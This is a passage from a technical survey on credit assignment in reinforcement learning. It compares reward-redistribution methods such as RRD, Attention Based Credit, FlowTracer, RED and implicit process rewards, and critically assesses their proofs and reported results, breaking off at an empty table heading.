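L_K = L + E[ T² · Var(r̂) · (1/K) · (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1)) ],

where Var(r̂) is the variance of the predicted rewards within an episode. RRD therefore prefers rewards that are nearly equal. In the two-action example with K = 1, the network sees either A or B alone and has to predict the return from twice its reward. The only perfect solution is 0.5 for each. This settles the ambiguity, but it would give the same answer if A had done all the work.

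The penalty is zero at K = T. The 1,000-step tasks use K = 64 by default, which reduces the penalty's weight to about 1.5% of its value at K = 1.

The experiments use robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with the usual stepwise rewards summed and given only at the end of each episode. Over 30 runs per task, RRD generally learned faster than RUDDER and reached better final policies. A variant that subtracts the variance penalty did worse in most tasks. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the plain regression being ill-posed, since it has far fewer returns than steps. Larger values of K generally helped, though the gain was clear only in HalfCheetah, where episodes last longest on average.

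These tasks suit the method because their hidden return is, by construction, a sum of stepwise rewards. In a mathematical solution, by contrast, one wrong line can spoil the whole, and a preference for equal rewards would tend to hide that line. RRD's lead over RUDDER also does not necessarily come from more accurate credit, because RRD can reuse old episodes, whereas RUDDER needs fresh ones from the current policy.

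### Uniform spreading

With K = 1, RRD becomes almost the same as an earlier method by Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*. They replace an episode's return with an average over past episodes that share a step with it. This leads to what they call a guidance reward:

r_g(s, a) = E[ R | the episode contains (s, a) ].

The method gives every step in an episode the same credit, then averages each step's credit over all the episodes that contain it. It rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and needs no extra network.

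Spreading the return evenly gives every action in an episode the same reward, so only averaging over episodes can distinguish between actions. If episodes with action X have an average return of 0.8 and those with its alternative X′ have 0.3, the guidance rewards for X and X′ differ by 0.5. If a choice has no effect on the return and is unrelated to the choices that do, the differences between its alternatives average out, as they do with GRPO's shared credit. Guidance rewards also arrive immediately, so TD learning need not carry a final reward back through the episode. But they do not identify causes, and in the two-action example A and B each get a guidance reward of 1.

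Gangwani and colleagues illustrate this on a 50 × 50 grid, where an episode lasts 150 steps and the only reward is minus the final distance to a goal. Q-learning did better with guidance rewards than with the original reward. After 15,000 episodes, the guidance rewards were sensible along the diagonal from start to goal but imprecise in the other two corners, which the agent had no need to visit. Credit can evidently be wrong in many places without hurting the policy, as long as it ranks the actions correctly in the states the policy visits.

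For text, most of the benefit is likely to disappear because a long prefix almost never recurs. The average then contains one return, and every token gets the response's own score. The robot version in the same paper also uses a single return per step, but relies on its value network to generalize between similar states. Guidance rewards also do not preserve the original total. Since they are never negative, an agent may collect more of them by prolonging an episode, much as a bonus per token rewards length.

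### Causal structure

*Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) keeps the sum-matching loss but restricts what the reward may depend on. A simulated robot's state is a list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. The method learns binary masks that select which of these numbers, and which parts of the action, affect the reward. A sparsity penalty encourages a small selection. The policy then receives only the numbers that affect the predicted reward, directly or through later states.

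In eight MuJoCo tasks with five runs each, this method beat both RRD and uniform spreading. It reached about 15,000 in HalfCheetah and 6,500 in Ant, while the best alternatives reached 12,500 and 6,000. Part of the gain comes from the policy's smaller input, since a version without it did worse. For Ant, Zhang and colleagues also plot the predicted rewards beside the hidden true ones, and the two agree closely. This agreement is more direct evidence of accurate credit than a higher score, but it covers only a few examples. The masks need careful tuning. In Swimmer, the average final return was 159 without the sparsity penalty on state variables, 262 with a moderate penalty and 158 with a strong one, and returns varied widely between runs.

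Zhang and colleagues also claim to prove that the true stepwise rewards are identifiable, meaning that the data determine them. Their proof writes the return as a linear function of features and solves for the weights by ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. A ridge solution is always unique. In the two-action example it is

r̂(A) = r̂(B) = 1/(2 + λ),

or roughly half each, whichever action caused the success. The proof therefore establishes that the method gives one answer, which is weaker than showing that the answer is true. The paper's other assumptions may exclude perfectly tied actions, but the step about rewards does not use them. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *A Causality-Inspired Spatial-Temporal Return Decomposition Approach for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar claim for the individual rewards of agents in a team.

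Knowledge from outside the regression can narrow the choice of how to split the reward. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) first estimates how much of a person's step count comes from the action and how much from their usual activity. It then splits a weekly reward among 12 decisions by matching sums, using only the part that comes from the action.

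Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, looks for causes by counting how often each part of the state changes after each action and testing whether the frequencies differ. The method then averages full returns for each choice at the steps where an action has a detectable effect. Selvakumar compared it with his own implementation of RUDDER on a version of the watch-repair problem. The agent decides at the start whether to repair a watch of one of four brands, and the sale follows 50 steps later, after random transport costs. Under the paper's parameters, repairing gains 3.5 on average for two brands and loses 1.5 for the other two, while the return from a repaired watch has a standard deviation of about 11.

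Both methods reached 95% correct decisions in all 20 runs. RUDDER needed 3,327 episodes on average (between 1,603 and 10,936) and bookmarking needed 1,532 (between 1,196 and 7,757), with p < 0.001.

The difference is real but is weak evidence about causal discovery. Nineteen of the 20 bookmarking runs finished between episodes 1,196 and 1,221. The method forces 60 trials of each choice for each brand, or 480 in total, and the 95% target applies to the latest 750 episodes. These fixed requirements explain nearly all of its learning time. The random transport counters are still at zero when the agent decides, so a table of average returns by brand and choice would pool the same episodes as bookmarking does. The comparison does not include such a table. This RUDDER implementation found a workable split in every run, but its learning time varied almost sevenfold between runs on a task with a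 single decision. Selvakumar reports only one LSTM configuration, and another might learn faster.

### Aligned demonstrations

All these methods need some successful episodes to learn from, and in hard tasks an agent may never produce one on its own. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) starts from a few demonstrations instead. It aligns them as biologists align related proteins, inserting gaps until the matching parts line up, and then builds a profile of what usually occurs at each position. It redistributes reward according to this profile. For example, if several players all gather wood, make a pickaxe and mine iron, with different detours in between, the profile keeps those shared events in order. Matching a new episode against the profile can then show how far it has progressed.

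Patil and colleagues tested the method on ObtainDiamond, a Minecraft task that requires a long chain of gathering and crafting. The agent mined a diamond, "though not frequently". This is notable given so few demonstrations, but it does not show that each event got the right credit. A profile records what successful episodes have in common. If every player also jumps before mining, the profile includes the jump as well as the pickaxe, and without failed episodes for comparison, there is no way to tell whether the jump mattered as the pickaxe did.

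### Attention as credit

In *Self-Attentional Credit Assignment for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Ferret, Marinier and colleagues (2020) assign credit using attention weights, which determine how a Transformer combines information from earlier steps. Their method, SECRET, trains a separate Transformer to predict whether the reward at each step is negative, zero or positive, as predicting its size worked poorly. When the network correctly predicts a nonzero reward, each earlier step is credited with that reward multiplied by the step's attention weight. SECRET averages these credits into a potential for each state and adds the corresponding shaping reward, so errors in the attention can slow learning but do not change which policies are optimal.

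Ferret and colleagues hide part of the state from the predictor to prevent explaining away. In their Triggers maze, a prize is worth +1 if the agent has already activated every switch and −1 otherwise, and the predictor's input is only the 3 × 3 squares around the agent. After training the predictor on 40,000 random episodes, they counted attention above 0.2 as credit and compared it with the switch activations. On average, 96% of the credited steps were activations, and 94% of all activations received credit. Agents with the shaped reward also learned faster in new mazes, including larger ones and ones with reversed controls.

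This is unusually good evidence that credit went to the right steps, but the conditions were favourable. The predictor had one attention layer with a single head (one set of attention weights), it had to use the past because its input was restricted, and random behaviour kept actions from always occurring together. A language reward model has many layers and heads, takes the entire text as input, and is trained on responses full of habitual phrases. Chan and colleagues object instead to the extra predictor that nearly all such methods must train, and they replace it with the attention of the existing reward model.

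## Attention Based Credit: sharing the reward by the reward model's attention

Attention Based Credit (ABC), which Chan and colleagues published in February 2024, splits a reward model's score among the tokens of a response in proportion to the model's attention weights over those tokens. The model already computes these weights when it scores the response, so ABC adds almost no computation.

### From attention weights to token rewards

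A Transformer reward model represents each token by a vector and updates the vectors layer by layer. Within a layer, each attention head calculates how much every position draws on every token. The weight of token i at position t is

α(t, i) ∝ exp(qₜ · kᵢ / √d),

where qₜ (the query) comes from the vector at position t, kᵢ (the key) comes from the vector at token i, and d is the length of these vectors. The weights at each position sum to one.

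The model calculates the score from the vector at the last position, so ABC takes the last layer's weights at that position and averages them over the heads. It then drops the weights on the prompt and rescales the rest to sum to one over the response. Token i's reward is its share αᵢ times the score R. A parameter β between 0 and 1 mixes these rewards with the ordinary final reward:

rᵢ = β αᵢ R, plus (1 − β) R if i is the last token.

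With β = 0 this is standard training, and with β = 1 the shares replace the final reward completely. The total reward is R for every value of β.

Suppose the response is "The film was great." with a score of 2, and the last position puts 20% of its attention on the prompt and 80% on the five response tokens.

| Token | Attention | Share | Reward, β = 1 | Reward, β = 0.5 | Reward-to-go, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
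| The | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| film | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 1.9 |
| was | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.7 |
| great | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| . | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 1.30 | 0.6 |

Attention Based Credit uses the last layer and a plain average over its heads, and both choices are assumptions. Chan and colleagues consider the last layer the most relevant to the score, but Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) note in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that such averages are unreliable as attributions.

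### The shaping proof

Proposition 3.1 in the ABC paper states that a policy that is optimal under ABC's rewards is also optimal under the original reward. The proof relies on the shaping theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell. As the potential Φ, Chan and colleagues propose the part of the score that ABC has handed out so far:

Φ(sₜ) = R · (α₁ + … + αₜ).

The differences in Φ equal the extra rewards αᵢR, as they should, but Φ depends on the finished response as well as the prefix. R is the score of the finished response. The weights αᵢ also depend on the finished response, because they use the query at its last position and every later token receives part of the total weight.

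In the example, the prefix "The film was" has a combined share of 0.2, so its potential is 0.4. If the model had continued with "dull." instead, the score might have been −2 and the prefix's share 0.3, which would give the same state a different potential, −0.6.

Chan and colleagues define R as the score of the completion that the policy would produce from the present prefix. If the policy always picks its most likely token, this makes Φ a function of the prefix. But if an action is not the most likely token, Φ refers to one completion before the action and a different one after it, so the difference in Φ no longer gives that token's share of the reward. A proof about optimal policies has to cover such actions.

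The potential also ends at R instead of zero, so it does not meet the theorem's end condition. The proof uses a version that adds the shares to the full final reward, so a response's total reward is 2R.

The proposition's conclusion is still true because every response earns R in one version and 2R in the other, which is RUDDER's return equivalence up to a positive factor. This simpler argument also covers β = 1, where Chan and colleagues say that their proposition would not hold.

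However, ABC lacks the protection that a true potential gives under full reward-to-go. A token's credit is the final score minus the earlier tokens' shares, and those shares depend on the tokens that come later. Suppose one token leads to a score of 2.0 with half the attention on the prefix, while an alternative leads to 1.5 with a tenth of the attention there. Their credits are 1.0 and 1.35, so the worse token gets more credit. The best policy is unchanged, but the updates can push the model away from it.

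### The 2024 experiments

Chan and colleagues compared ABC with standard PPO and with uniform spreading, a version of Gangwani and colleagues' method that divides the score equally among the tokens. Within each task, they used the same training settings for all methods. They ran every experiment on a single 48 GB graphics processor.

In the sentiment task, GPT-2 learned to write positive film reviews, and the score was the difference between a classifier's outputs for "positive" and "negative". In the summarization task, the six-billion-parameter GPT-J summarized Reddit posts. The dialogue task used a seven-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and a three-billion-parameter reward model trained on people's judgements of helpfulness. The table shows the average reward during training with 95% confidence intervals.

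| Task | ABC | Standard PPO | Uniform spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
| Summarization | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

ABC had the highest average in all three tasks, but the attention weights were clearly useful only in the sentiment task. There, ABC reached standard PPO's best level in fewer than half the steps, and its results varied less over the ten runs. In dialogue, uniform spreading achieved 0.66 of ABC's 0.77-point gain without any information about which tokens mattered. In summarization, the intervals of all three methods overlap. The paper does not state how many runs produced the summarization and dialogue results.

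A test with longer reviews supports the same conclusion. Chan and colleagues forced the GPT-2 responses into four length ranges, from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. Standard PPO became less stable as the length grew and often collapsed after finding a good policy, but every method that gave a reward at each token, including uniform spreading, remained stable. The researchers acknowledge this and add that better settings might have stabilized standard PPO.

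Spreading the score probably helps because PPO computes each token's advantage as a sum that gives less weight to later terms. With λ = 0.95 and a value network that still predicts zero everywhere, a final reward 100 tokens away contributes only 0.6% of the score to a token's advantage. If the score is spread evenly over a 150-token response, the token's own reward and those that follow contribute about 13%. A good value network would remove most of this difference, but PPO doesn't have one early in training.

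Chan and colleagues also report a much smaller value-network error with ABC in the dialogue task, which they attribute to less noisy targets. Part of the reduction may instead come from smaller targets, because under ABC the reward still to come shrinks as the response proceeds, while under standard PPO the network has to predict the whole score at every token.

For the dialogue models, they also used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model chooses between two responses. It chose ABC's response over standard PPO's 69.32% of the time, with a margin of 1.62 points. This large difference favours rewards at each token, but it isn't evidence for attention in particular, because the comparison did not include the model trained with uniform spreading.

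### Same-sign credit and other limits

Attention weights are never negative, so at β = 1 every token's reward has the same sign as the score. If the reward model attends strongly to one bad phrase in a good response, that phrase gets a large positive reward. Chan and colleagues reply that a response with both good and bad parts will tend to score near zero, which makes all its token rewards small. Smaller rewards limit the damage but still don't distinguish the good parts from the bad ones.

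Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, give the example of a review that begins "While some scenes were initially disturbing to sit through" and ends in praise. ABC cannot give "disturbing to sit through" a negative reward. Here it also puts much of the credit on the final full stop and almost none on important earlier words. One likely reason is that by the last layer, the vector at the full stop can already contain information from the whole sentence. A high weight there therefore need not mean that the full stop raised the score. This error is fairly harmless, because a reward concentrated on the last token is close to standard training. High weights on a stock phrase in the middle of a response would be a bigger problem.

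The sign can also be arbitrary. Training on preferences determines only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave a reward model's predicted preferences unchanged. Standard PPO would absorb the 5 into its baseline, but ABC would give each token an extra 5αᵢ, which favours tokens that receive more attention. A baseline computed only from the prefix can't remove all of this extra reward. The sentiment score avoids the ambiguity because its zero is where the classifier assigns equal probability to "positive" and "negative".

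ABC also requires the policy and the reward model to use the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), because otherwise the weights will not line up with the policy's actions. Chan and colleagues warn that raising the reward more efficiently may make the policy over-fit the reward model's mistakes. They saw no more over-fitting than with standard PPO, but say they have not explored this fully.

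### Independent tests of ABC

Two groups that proposed rival methods have since used ABC as a baseline. In *RED*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA models on Nectar, a question-answering dataset, and on Reddit summaries. ABC scored below standard PPO in all four comparisons.

| Task and model | Before training | Standard PPO | PPO with ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA-7B | −1.85 | 1.46 | −0.43 |
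| Questions, LLaMA3-8B | 2.51 | 3.97 | 2.48 |
| Summaries, LLaMA-7B | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Summaries, LLaMA3-8B | −0.10 | 1.88 | 1.68 |

ABC training did not improve LLaMA3 on Nectar. Li and colleagues suggest that attention misrepresents what the reward model relied on and so misguides the policy. This fits the results, but they did not test spreading the reward evenly across tokens, which would show whether the problem was the attention weights or how the training handled rewards at every token. The tables also don't report variation between runs. ABC did better in one case with GPT-4 as the judge, which preferred the ABC-trained LLaMA-7B's summaries to the starting model's 60.5% of the time, against 56.5% for standard PPO.

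Cao and colleagues used five seeds and, for the sentiment and dialogue tasks, Chan and colleagues' code. A language-model judge preferred their method's dialogue responses to those of standard PPO 56.3% of the time and to ABC's 54.9% of the time. For summaries, the figures were 61.2% and 60.3%. If ABC were as far ahead of standard PPO as the 69.32% figure implies, their method should have won noticeably less often against ABC than against standard PPO. The evidence is indirect, but the 2024 result looks like an upper estimate.

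Their results for uniform spreading also differ from those of 2024, when it did worse than standard PPO in the sentiment task and better in dialogue. On the test sets, it scored 7.73 against 6.86 for standard PPO in the sentiment task and 6.17 against 6.93 in dialogue. Chan and colleagues reported averages during training, which may explain part of the difference. The benefit of spreading a reward evidently depends on details of the training set-up, and a small lead over uniform spreading presumably does too.

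### Credit from the policy's own attention

The 2024 paper already included a variant that took the weights from the policy's attention instead of the reward model's. On the sentiment task, it did slightly better than spreading the reward uniformly and about as well as standard PPO. Chan and colleagues had expected it to do worse, since the policy's attention is not directly connected to the reward.

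This idea returned in mathematics training, where a program checks the final answer and there is often no reward model to take attention from. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, use the policy's attention to choose token weights for GRPO. After the model has written a response, they run it once more over the text to record attention in five of its middle layers. They then sort the attention heads by how far back these look on average and calculate two numbers for each token:

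- Future attention influence is the average attention that a token receives from tokens 10 to 100 places later, in the 30% of heads with the longest reach. Tokens that score high are called anchors.
- Windowed average attention distance measures how far back the model looks when it produces a token, in the 30% of heads with the shortest reach and with distances capped at 10. It tends to peak where a new phrase begins.

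One version multiplies the advantage by 1.5 for the 40% of tokens with the most future influence, called anchors. Another applies the same multiplier to the 40% of tokens where the attention distance changes most from one token to the next. A coupled version starts with the anchors, but if an anchor was highly predictable from the words before it, part of its bonus moves to the token that introduced it.

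The weight keeps the sign of the response's advantage, so this method also reinforces every token in a correct answer, including any mistakes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it does not judge whether individual steps are correct. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with responses of up to about 1,000 tokens.

| Tokens with extra weight | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
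| None (GRPO) | 37.1 | 39.4 |
| Random 40% | 37.1 | 39.6 |
| Most future influence | 38.2 | 42.1 |
| Largest change in attention distance | 38.6 | 41.3 |
| Coupled version | 39.2 | 43.2 |

The random control is needed because the extra weight enlarges the average update by about 20%, which could improve results by itself. Here the larger update alone brought almost no gain, though on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, it raised accuracy from 52.6% to 55.0%, compared with 63.1% for the coupled version. When the researchers gave the bonus to the 40% of tokens with the *least* future influence, the 8B model's average fell to 33.1, six points below GRPO. Placing the weight at random was therefore harmless, but consistently favouring the least influential tokens lowered the average by more than the best version raised it. This is what one would expect if random errors average out and systematic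 ones do not.

The size of the gain is less certain. The coupled version scored 43.2 with 40% of the tokens selected, but only 40.6 with 20%, 40.2 with 60% and 40.7 with 80%. A real effect would usually change more smoothly with the share of tokens selected. The comparison of settings uses the same benchmarks as the main results, so 40% may have been chosen because of a lucky run, and the tables don't show how much scores vary between runs.

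Li and colleagues also tested whether anchors influence the text that follows. In 70 problems, they replaced a token with other likely candidates and let the model continue. The new continuation shared less vocabulary with the original when they replaced an anchor (an overlap of 0.53) than when they replaced a token with little influence (0.63). Anchors thus seem to influence the wording and perhaps the reasoning. But a token deserves credit only if it makes the solution more likely to be right, and a token that redirects the solution doesn't necessarily do that.

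### Following attention to the answer

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, from an overlapping team, criticize the direct use of attention weights. Much attention goes to text that never affects the answer, and tokens close to the answer get too much credit merely because they are close. Their method, FlowTracer, treats the tokens as points in a network and the attention that a later token k pays to an earlier token i as the capacity Wᵢₖ of a link between them. It first calculates how much of each token's influence can reach the answer,

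h(i) = Σₖ Wᵢₖ h(k),

with h = 1 at the answer, and then rescales each link:

W′ᵢₖ = Wᵢₖ h(k) / h(i).

Suppose a token has a link of 0.6 to a remark that the solution later abandons (h = 0.1) and a link of 0.2 to an equation that leads to the answer (h = 0.9). The token's h is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.24. Dividing each term by this sum gives rescaled links of 0.25 and 0.75, so three quarters of the token's influence passes through the equation. With raw attention, three quarters would pass through the remark. FlowTracer sends one unit of flow from the prompt through the rescaled links, ranks the tokens by how much flow each receives, and multiplies the advantage of the top 40% by 1.5. The extra computation lengthens training by 2% to 5%.

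In the same mathematics tests, FlowTracer scored 39.4 with the 4B model and 43.4 with the 8B model, against 38.6 and 41.3 for the attention baseline. But that baseline's scores match those of the attention-distance version in the 2025 paper on every benchmark. The coupled version had already scored 39.2 and 43.2, so tracing the flow added only 0.2 points to the best earlier result. With responses of up to about 8,000 tokens, the lead over the coupled version grew to 1.3 points for the 4B model (48.6 against 47.3). For the 8B model at that length, FlowTracer scored 52.5, while plain attention scored 50.9, no better than random selection.

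Dong and colleagues also tested whether blocking high-flow tokens changes the outcome. They hid 20% of the tokens from later ones and let the model continue its solutions to school mathematics problems. The answer switched between right and wrong in 14.9% of cases when they hid the tokens with the most flow, 4.5% when they hid random tokens and 0.5% when they hid those with the least. This is closer to a test of credit than a change in wording is, but it shows only that later steps need the information stored at these positions, not that the token chosen there was a good one.

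When Dong and colleagues used the flow itself as the weight instead of selecting the top 40%, the 4B model's average fell to 28.7, below GRPO's 37.1, because a few tokens carry most of the flow. Compressing the values with a logarithm raised it to 37.4. They conclude that flow is more reliable for ranking tokens than for measuring how much each one matters. This is relevant to ABC because it relies on exact proportions. However, ABC uses them as rewards, so a value network can offset some of the error.

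They also divided the tokens into delimiters, such as punctuation and line breaks, and content tokens, such as words and symbols, and gave the bonus to the top 40% within one group at a time. Delimiters alone brought the average to 38.8, about three quarters of FlowTracer's full gain, while content tokens alone brought it to 37.6. Dong and colleagues see delimiters as places where the model gathers what it has worked out so far. If so, the attention on a line break reflects the quality of the step before it, but the bonus goes to the line break rather than the tokens that made the step correct.

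## RED and implicit process rewards: scoring every prefix

RED uses the reward model to score every prefix of a response and gives each token the amount by which it changed the score. Attention weights, by contrast, show at most which positions the reward model drew on. Li, Chang and colleagues (2024) introduced RED's method in *R3HF*, and Li and colleagues published a revised version under the name RED in November 2025.

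### The change in score as a reward

If R(x, y₁…yₜ) is the reward model's score for the prompt x and the first t tokens of the response, token t receives

rₜ = R(x, y₁…yₜ) − R(x, y₁…yₜ₋₁).

Scoring every prefix adds very little computation. The reward model's computation at each position uses only the text up to that point, so RED can apply the model's final scoring layer at every position and get all the prefix scores in one pass over the response.

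In PPO, these rewards replace the final score, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same. A parameter β_c can mix them with the ordinary final reward, as β does in ABC, but most experiments use β_c = 1, which means no mixing. Li and colleagues also apply RED to RLOO, an algorithm without a value network that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

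The formula is RUDDER's difference between consecutive predictions, with the reward model as the predictor. RUDDER has to correct its prediction errors after the last step, but RED does not, because the reward model's final score is the return by definition. However, RED's reward model was trained to score only finished responses and stays fixed, whereas RUDDER's LSTM learns to predict the final return from every prefix and keeps learning as the policy changes.

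### A token that lowers the score

Suppose a reward model for positive film reviews gives the prompt alone a score of 0.2 and the response "The film was not bad." a score of 1.0.

| Token | Score of the prefix | RED reward | Reward-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| film | 0.3 | +0.1 | 0.8 |
| was | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| not | −0.9 | −1.2 | 0.7 |
| bad | 0.8 | +1.7 | 1.9 |
| . | 1.0 | +0.2 | 0.2 |

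"The film was not" resembles a complaint, so "not" gets a reward of −1.2, and "bad" then brings the score back up. The rewards add up to 0.8, which is the final score minus the prompt's score.

Now suppose the policy nearly always follows "not" with "bad" here. The expected final score after "not" is then close to 1.0. If 0.3 was the correct expected score before "not", then "not" should get about +0.7 and "bad" about zero, but RED penalizes "not".

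The harm depends on how the algorithm adds up the rewards. Full reward-to-go gives "not" +0.7, because the loss and the recovery cancel. With λ = 0.95, the setting in RED's experiments, and a value network that still predicts zero, "not" gets about +0.6. But if the recovery came 50 tokens later, "not" would get about −1.05 until the value network learned to predict the recovery.

### What the theory guarantees

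Li and colleagues correctly claim that RED has the same optimal policy as ordinary training. Its rewards add up to the final score minus the prompt's score, which is the same for every response to that prompt. Unlike ABC, RED is a case of potential-based shaping, where the potential is the prefix score and is set to zero at the end. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change RED's rewards, because the constant cancels in each difference between prefix scores. RED can also penalize a bad phrase in a good response.

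The paper's appendix also proves that shaping leaves the advantage unchanged. This is true of the exact advantage, but PPO's estimate does change when λ is below 1. If it didn't, RED would train the same policy as standard PPO and bring no benefit. RED in effect adds the prefix scores to the value network's predictions, so the network has to learn only the difference between the prefix score and the true expected score. This helps if the prefix scores are roughly right and slows learning if they are badly wrong.

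### Scores for unfinished responses

There is little reason to expect prefix scores to be right. The preference data consist of finished responses and the training loss uses only the score at the last position, so nothing in training determines what the scoring layer should output halfway through a sentence. It might rate the prefix as if it were the whole answer, in which case a correct but incomplete explanation would score badly, or it might produce a number with no clear meaning. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar mismatch for value networks that start as copies of a reward model and then receive only incomplete responses.

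Li and colleagues treat the reward model as a regression model that can score prefixes without retraining. They defend this mainly by citing RUDDER's claim that even a poor redistribution leads to correct learning, but return equivalence alone does not support that claim. They also offer two pieces of evidence.

One test of RED added random noise to each token's reward, with a standard deviation up to that of the response's own rewards, and corrected the total at the last token. RED still beat standard PPO. But independent noise has no preferred direction, so it averages out over many samples. The test did not cover systematic errors, such as a reward model scoring "not" too low whenever it appears.

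They also asked 20 people to judge the token rewards of 10 responses each, looking only at the most important words. The participants called 97% of them reasonable. This is weak evidence, because participants could only answer "reasonable" or "not reasonable" and the study had no comparison with, say, shuffled rewards or ABC's.

Li and colleagues say that a direct check is not feasible because no true token rewards are available. However, one could measure the error that matters by sampling many completions of a prefix from the policy and comparing their average score with the prefix score. This would take a lot of compute for every token but would be practical for a few hundred prefixes.

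### RED's results

The main experiments use the Nectar questions and Reddit summaries on which Li and colleagues also tested ABC. The table shows the average reward-model score on test prompts. It also shows the trained model's win rate against the starting model minus its loss rate, in percentage points, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Task and model | Score before training | Score, PPO | Score, RED | GPT-4 margin, PPO | GPT-4 margin, RED |
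|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA-7B | −1.85 | 1.46 | 3.48 | +2.0 | +39.0 |
| Questions, LLaMA3-8B | 2.51 | 3.97 | 5.63 | +12.5 | +13.0 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5 | −1.01 | 4.16 | 4.50 | +6.5 | +5.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA-7B | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.22 | +15.0 | +33.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA3-8B | −0.10 | 1.88 | 1.99 | +59.5 | +57.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 | −3.02 | 0.62 | 1.67 | +31.0 | +44.0 |

RED had the higher reward score in every row, though by only 0.004 for LLaMA-7B's summaries. GPT-4's margin improved clearly in three rows and hardly changed in the other three. With RLOO, RED raised LLaMA-7B's score on questions from −0.08 to 0.25 and its score on summaries from 0.202 to 0.205. RED also scored higher than direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO reached 1.94 and 3.03 on questions with the two LLaMA models.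 When 20 people chose among the responses to ten prompts per task, they picked RED's 42% of the time on questions and 46.5% on summaries, compared with 23.5% and 36.5% for standard PPO's.

RED therefore probably speeds up training in this set-up. ABC also rewards every token and did worse than standard PPO in the same experiments, so dense rewards alone are unlikely to explain the gain. But part of the gain may come from larger updates, since RED moved the policy further from its starting point early in training.

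The size of the benefit is uncertain. In the 2024 version of the paper, the reward model scored RED's LLaMA-7B summaries above the starting model's 92% of the time, against 73% for standard PPO. In the 2025 version, the figures were 81% and 77%. Another test added back the prompt's score, spread evenly over the tokens, which in theory should make no difference. The score on test questions fell from 3.48 to 2.77, although scores on training prompts were almost the same with and without the change. If a change that should have no effect can move the result by 0.7, the smaller gaps in the table may mean little.

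A third task used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harm, and RED redistributed both scores. With PPO and LLaMA-7B, RED raised helpfulness and lowered harm. With RLOO, it raised helpfulness from 1.33 to 2.27, but harm also rose, from 0.85 to 2.05, and the share of safe responses fell from 44% to 37%. The training objective, half the difference between helpfulness and harm, therefore fell from 0.24 to 0.11. Redistribution that keeps the optimal policy unchanged evidently does not ensure that training gets closer to that policy.

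RED also did poorly in a 2026 comparison described later. Li and colleagues themselves say that RED cannot accurately reward each reasoning step, which makes mathematics and programming difficult for it without special data.

### Building the split into the reward model

Yuan and colleagues design a reward model whose score is a sum over tokens from the start. It is a language model π_φ, which begins as a copy of a reference model π_ref. The score of a response y is

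r(y) = β log [π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)] = Σₜ β log [π_φ(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁)].

The two forms are equal because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Each term in the sum is a token's reward, called an implicit process reward. With β = 0.05, a token that has probability 0.6 under π_φ and 0.3 under π_ref receives a reward of 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035.

Training needs only a label for whether the final answer is right. The loss compares the label l, which is 1 or 0, with σ(r(y)), where σ is the logistic function that turns a score into a probability:

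L = −[ l log σ(r(y)) + (1 − l) log(1 − σ(r(y))) ].

DPO's loss for preference pairs also works, since it uses the same log ratio.

This loss depends only on the total, like the regression in least-squares return decomposition, where any amount of reward can move from a token to the tokens after it. The log ratio prevents this because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, so π_φ cannot raise the reward of all of them at once. If the totals for all possible responses are known, there is only one way to split them among the tokens.

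That split has a definite meaning. Yuan and colleagues prove that the sum of the rewards up to token t is

qₜ = β log E[ e^(r(y)/β) ],

where the average runs over the reference model's continuations of the prefix. They describe this as an exact expectation of the final score, or a Q-value. But it is an exponential average, which gives most weight to the best continuations, and a second proposition in the paper places it between the ordinary average and the maximum.

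At β = 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used in their experiments, qₜ can be very close to the maximum. Suppose finished responses score 1 or 0. If the reference model succeeds half the time from a prefix, qₜ is 0.97, and if it succeeds 1% of the time, qₜ is still 0.77. A token that reduces the chance of success from 50% to 1% therefore loses only 0.2, whereas RUDDER's optimal redistribution would take away 0.49. Yuan and colleagues consider the intermediate value a benefit, because estimates from a weak model's samples can miss correct solutions. But the token rewards differ from the policy's true advantages even if the reward model has learned every total perfectly.

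### Evidence from choosing solutions

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a reward model on eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems. Three models (a 7B Mistral model and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3.1-Instruct) then generated 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each of the 500 problems in the MATH-500 test set. For each problem, they used the reward model to select the solution whose lowest step reward was highest.

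| Reward model | Average accuracy of the chosen solution |
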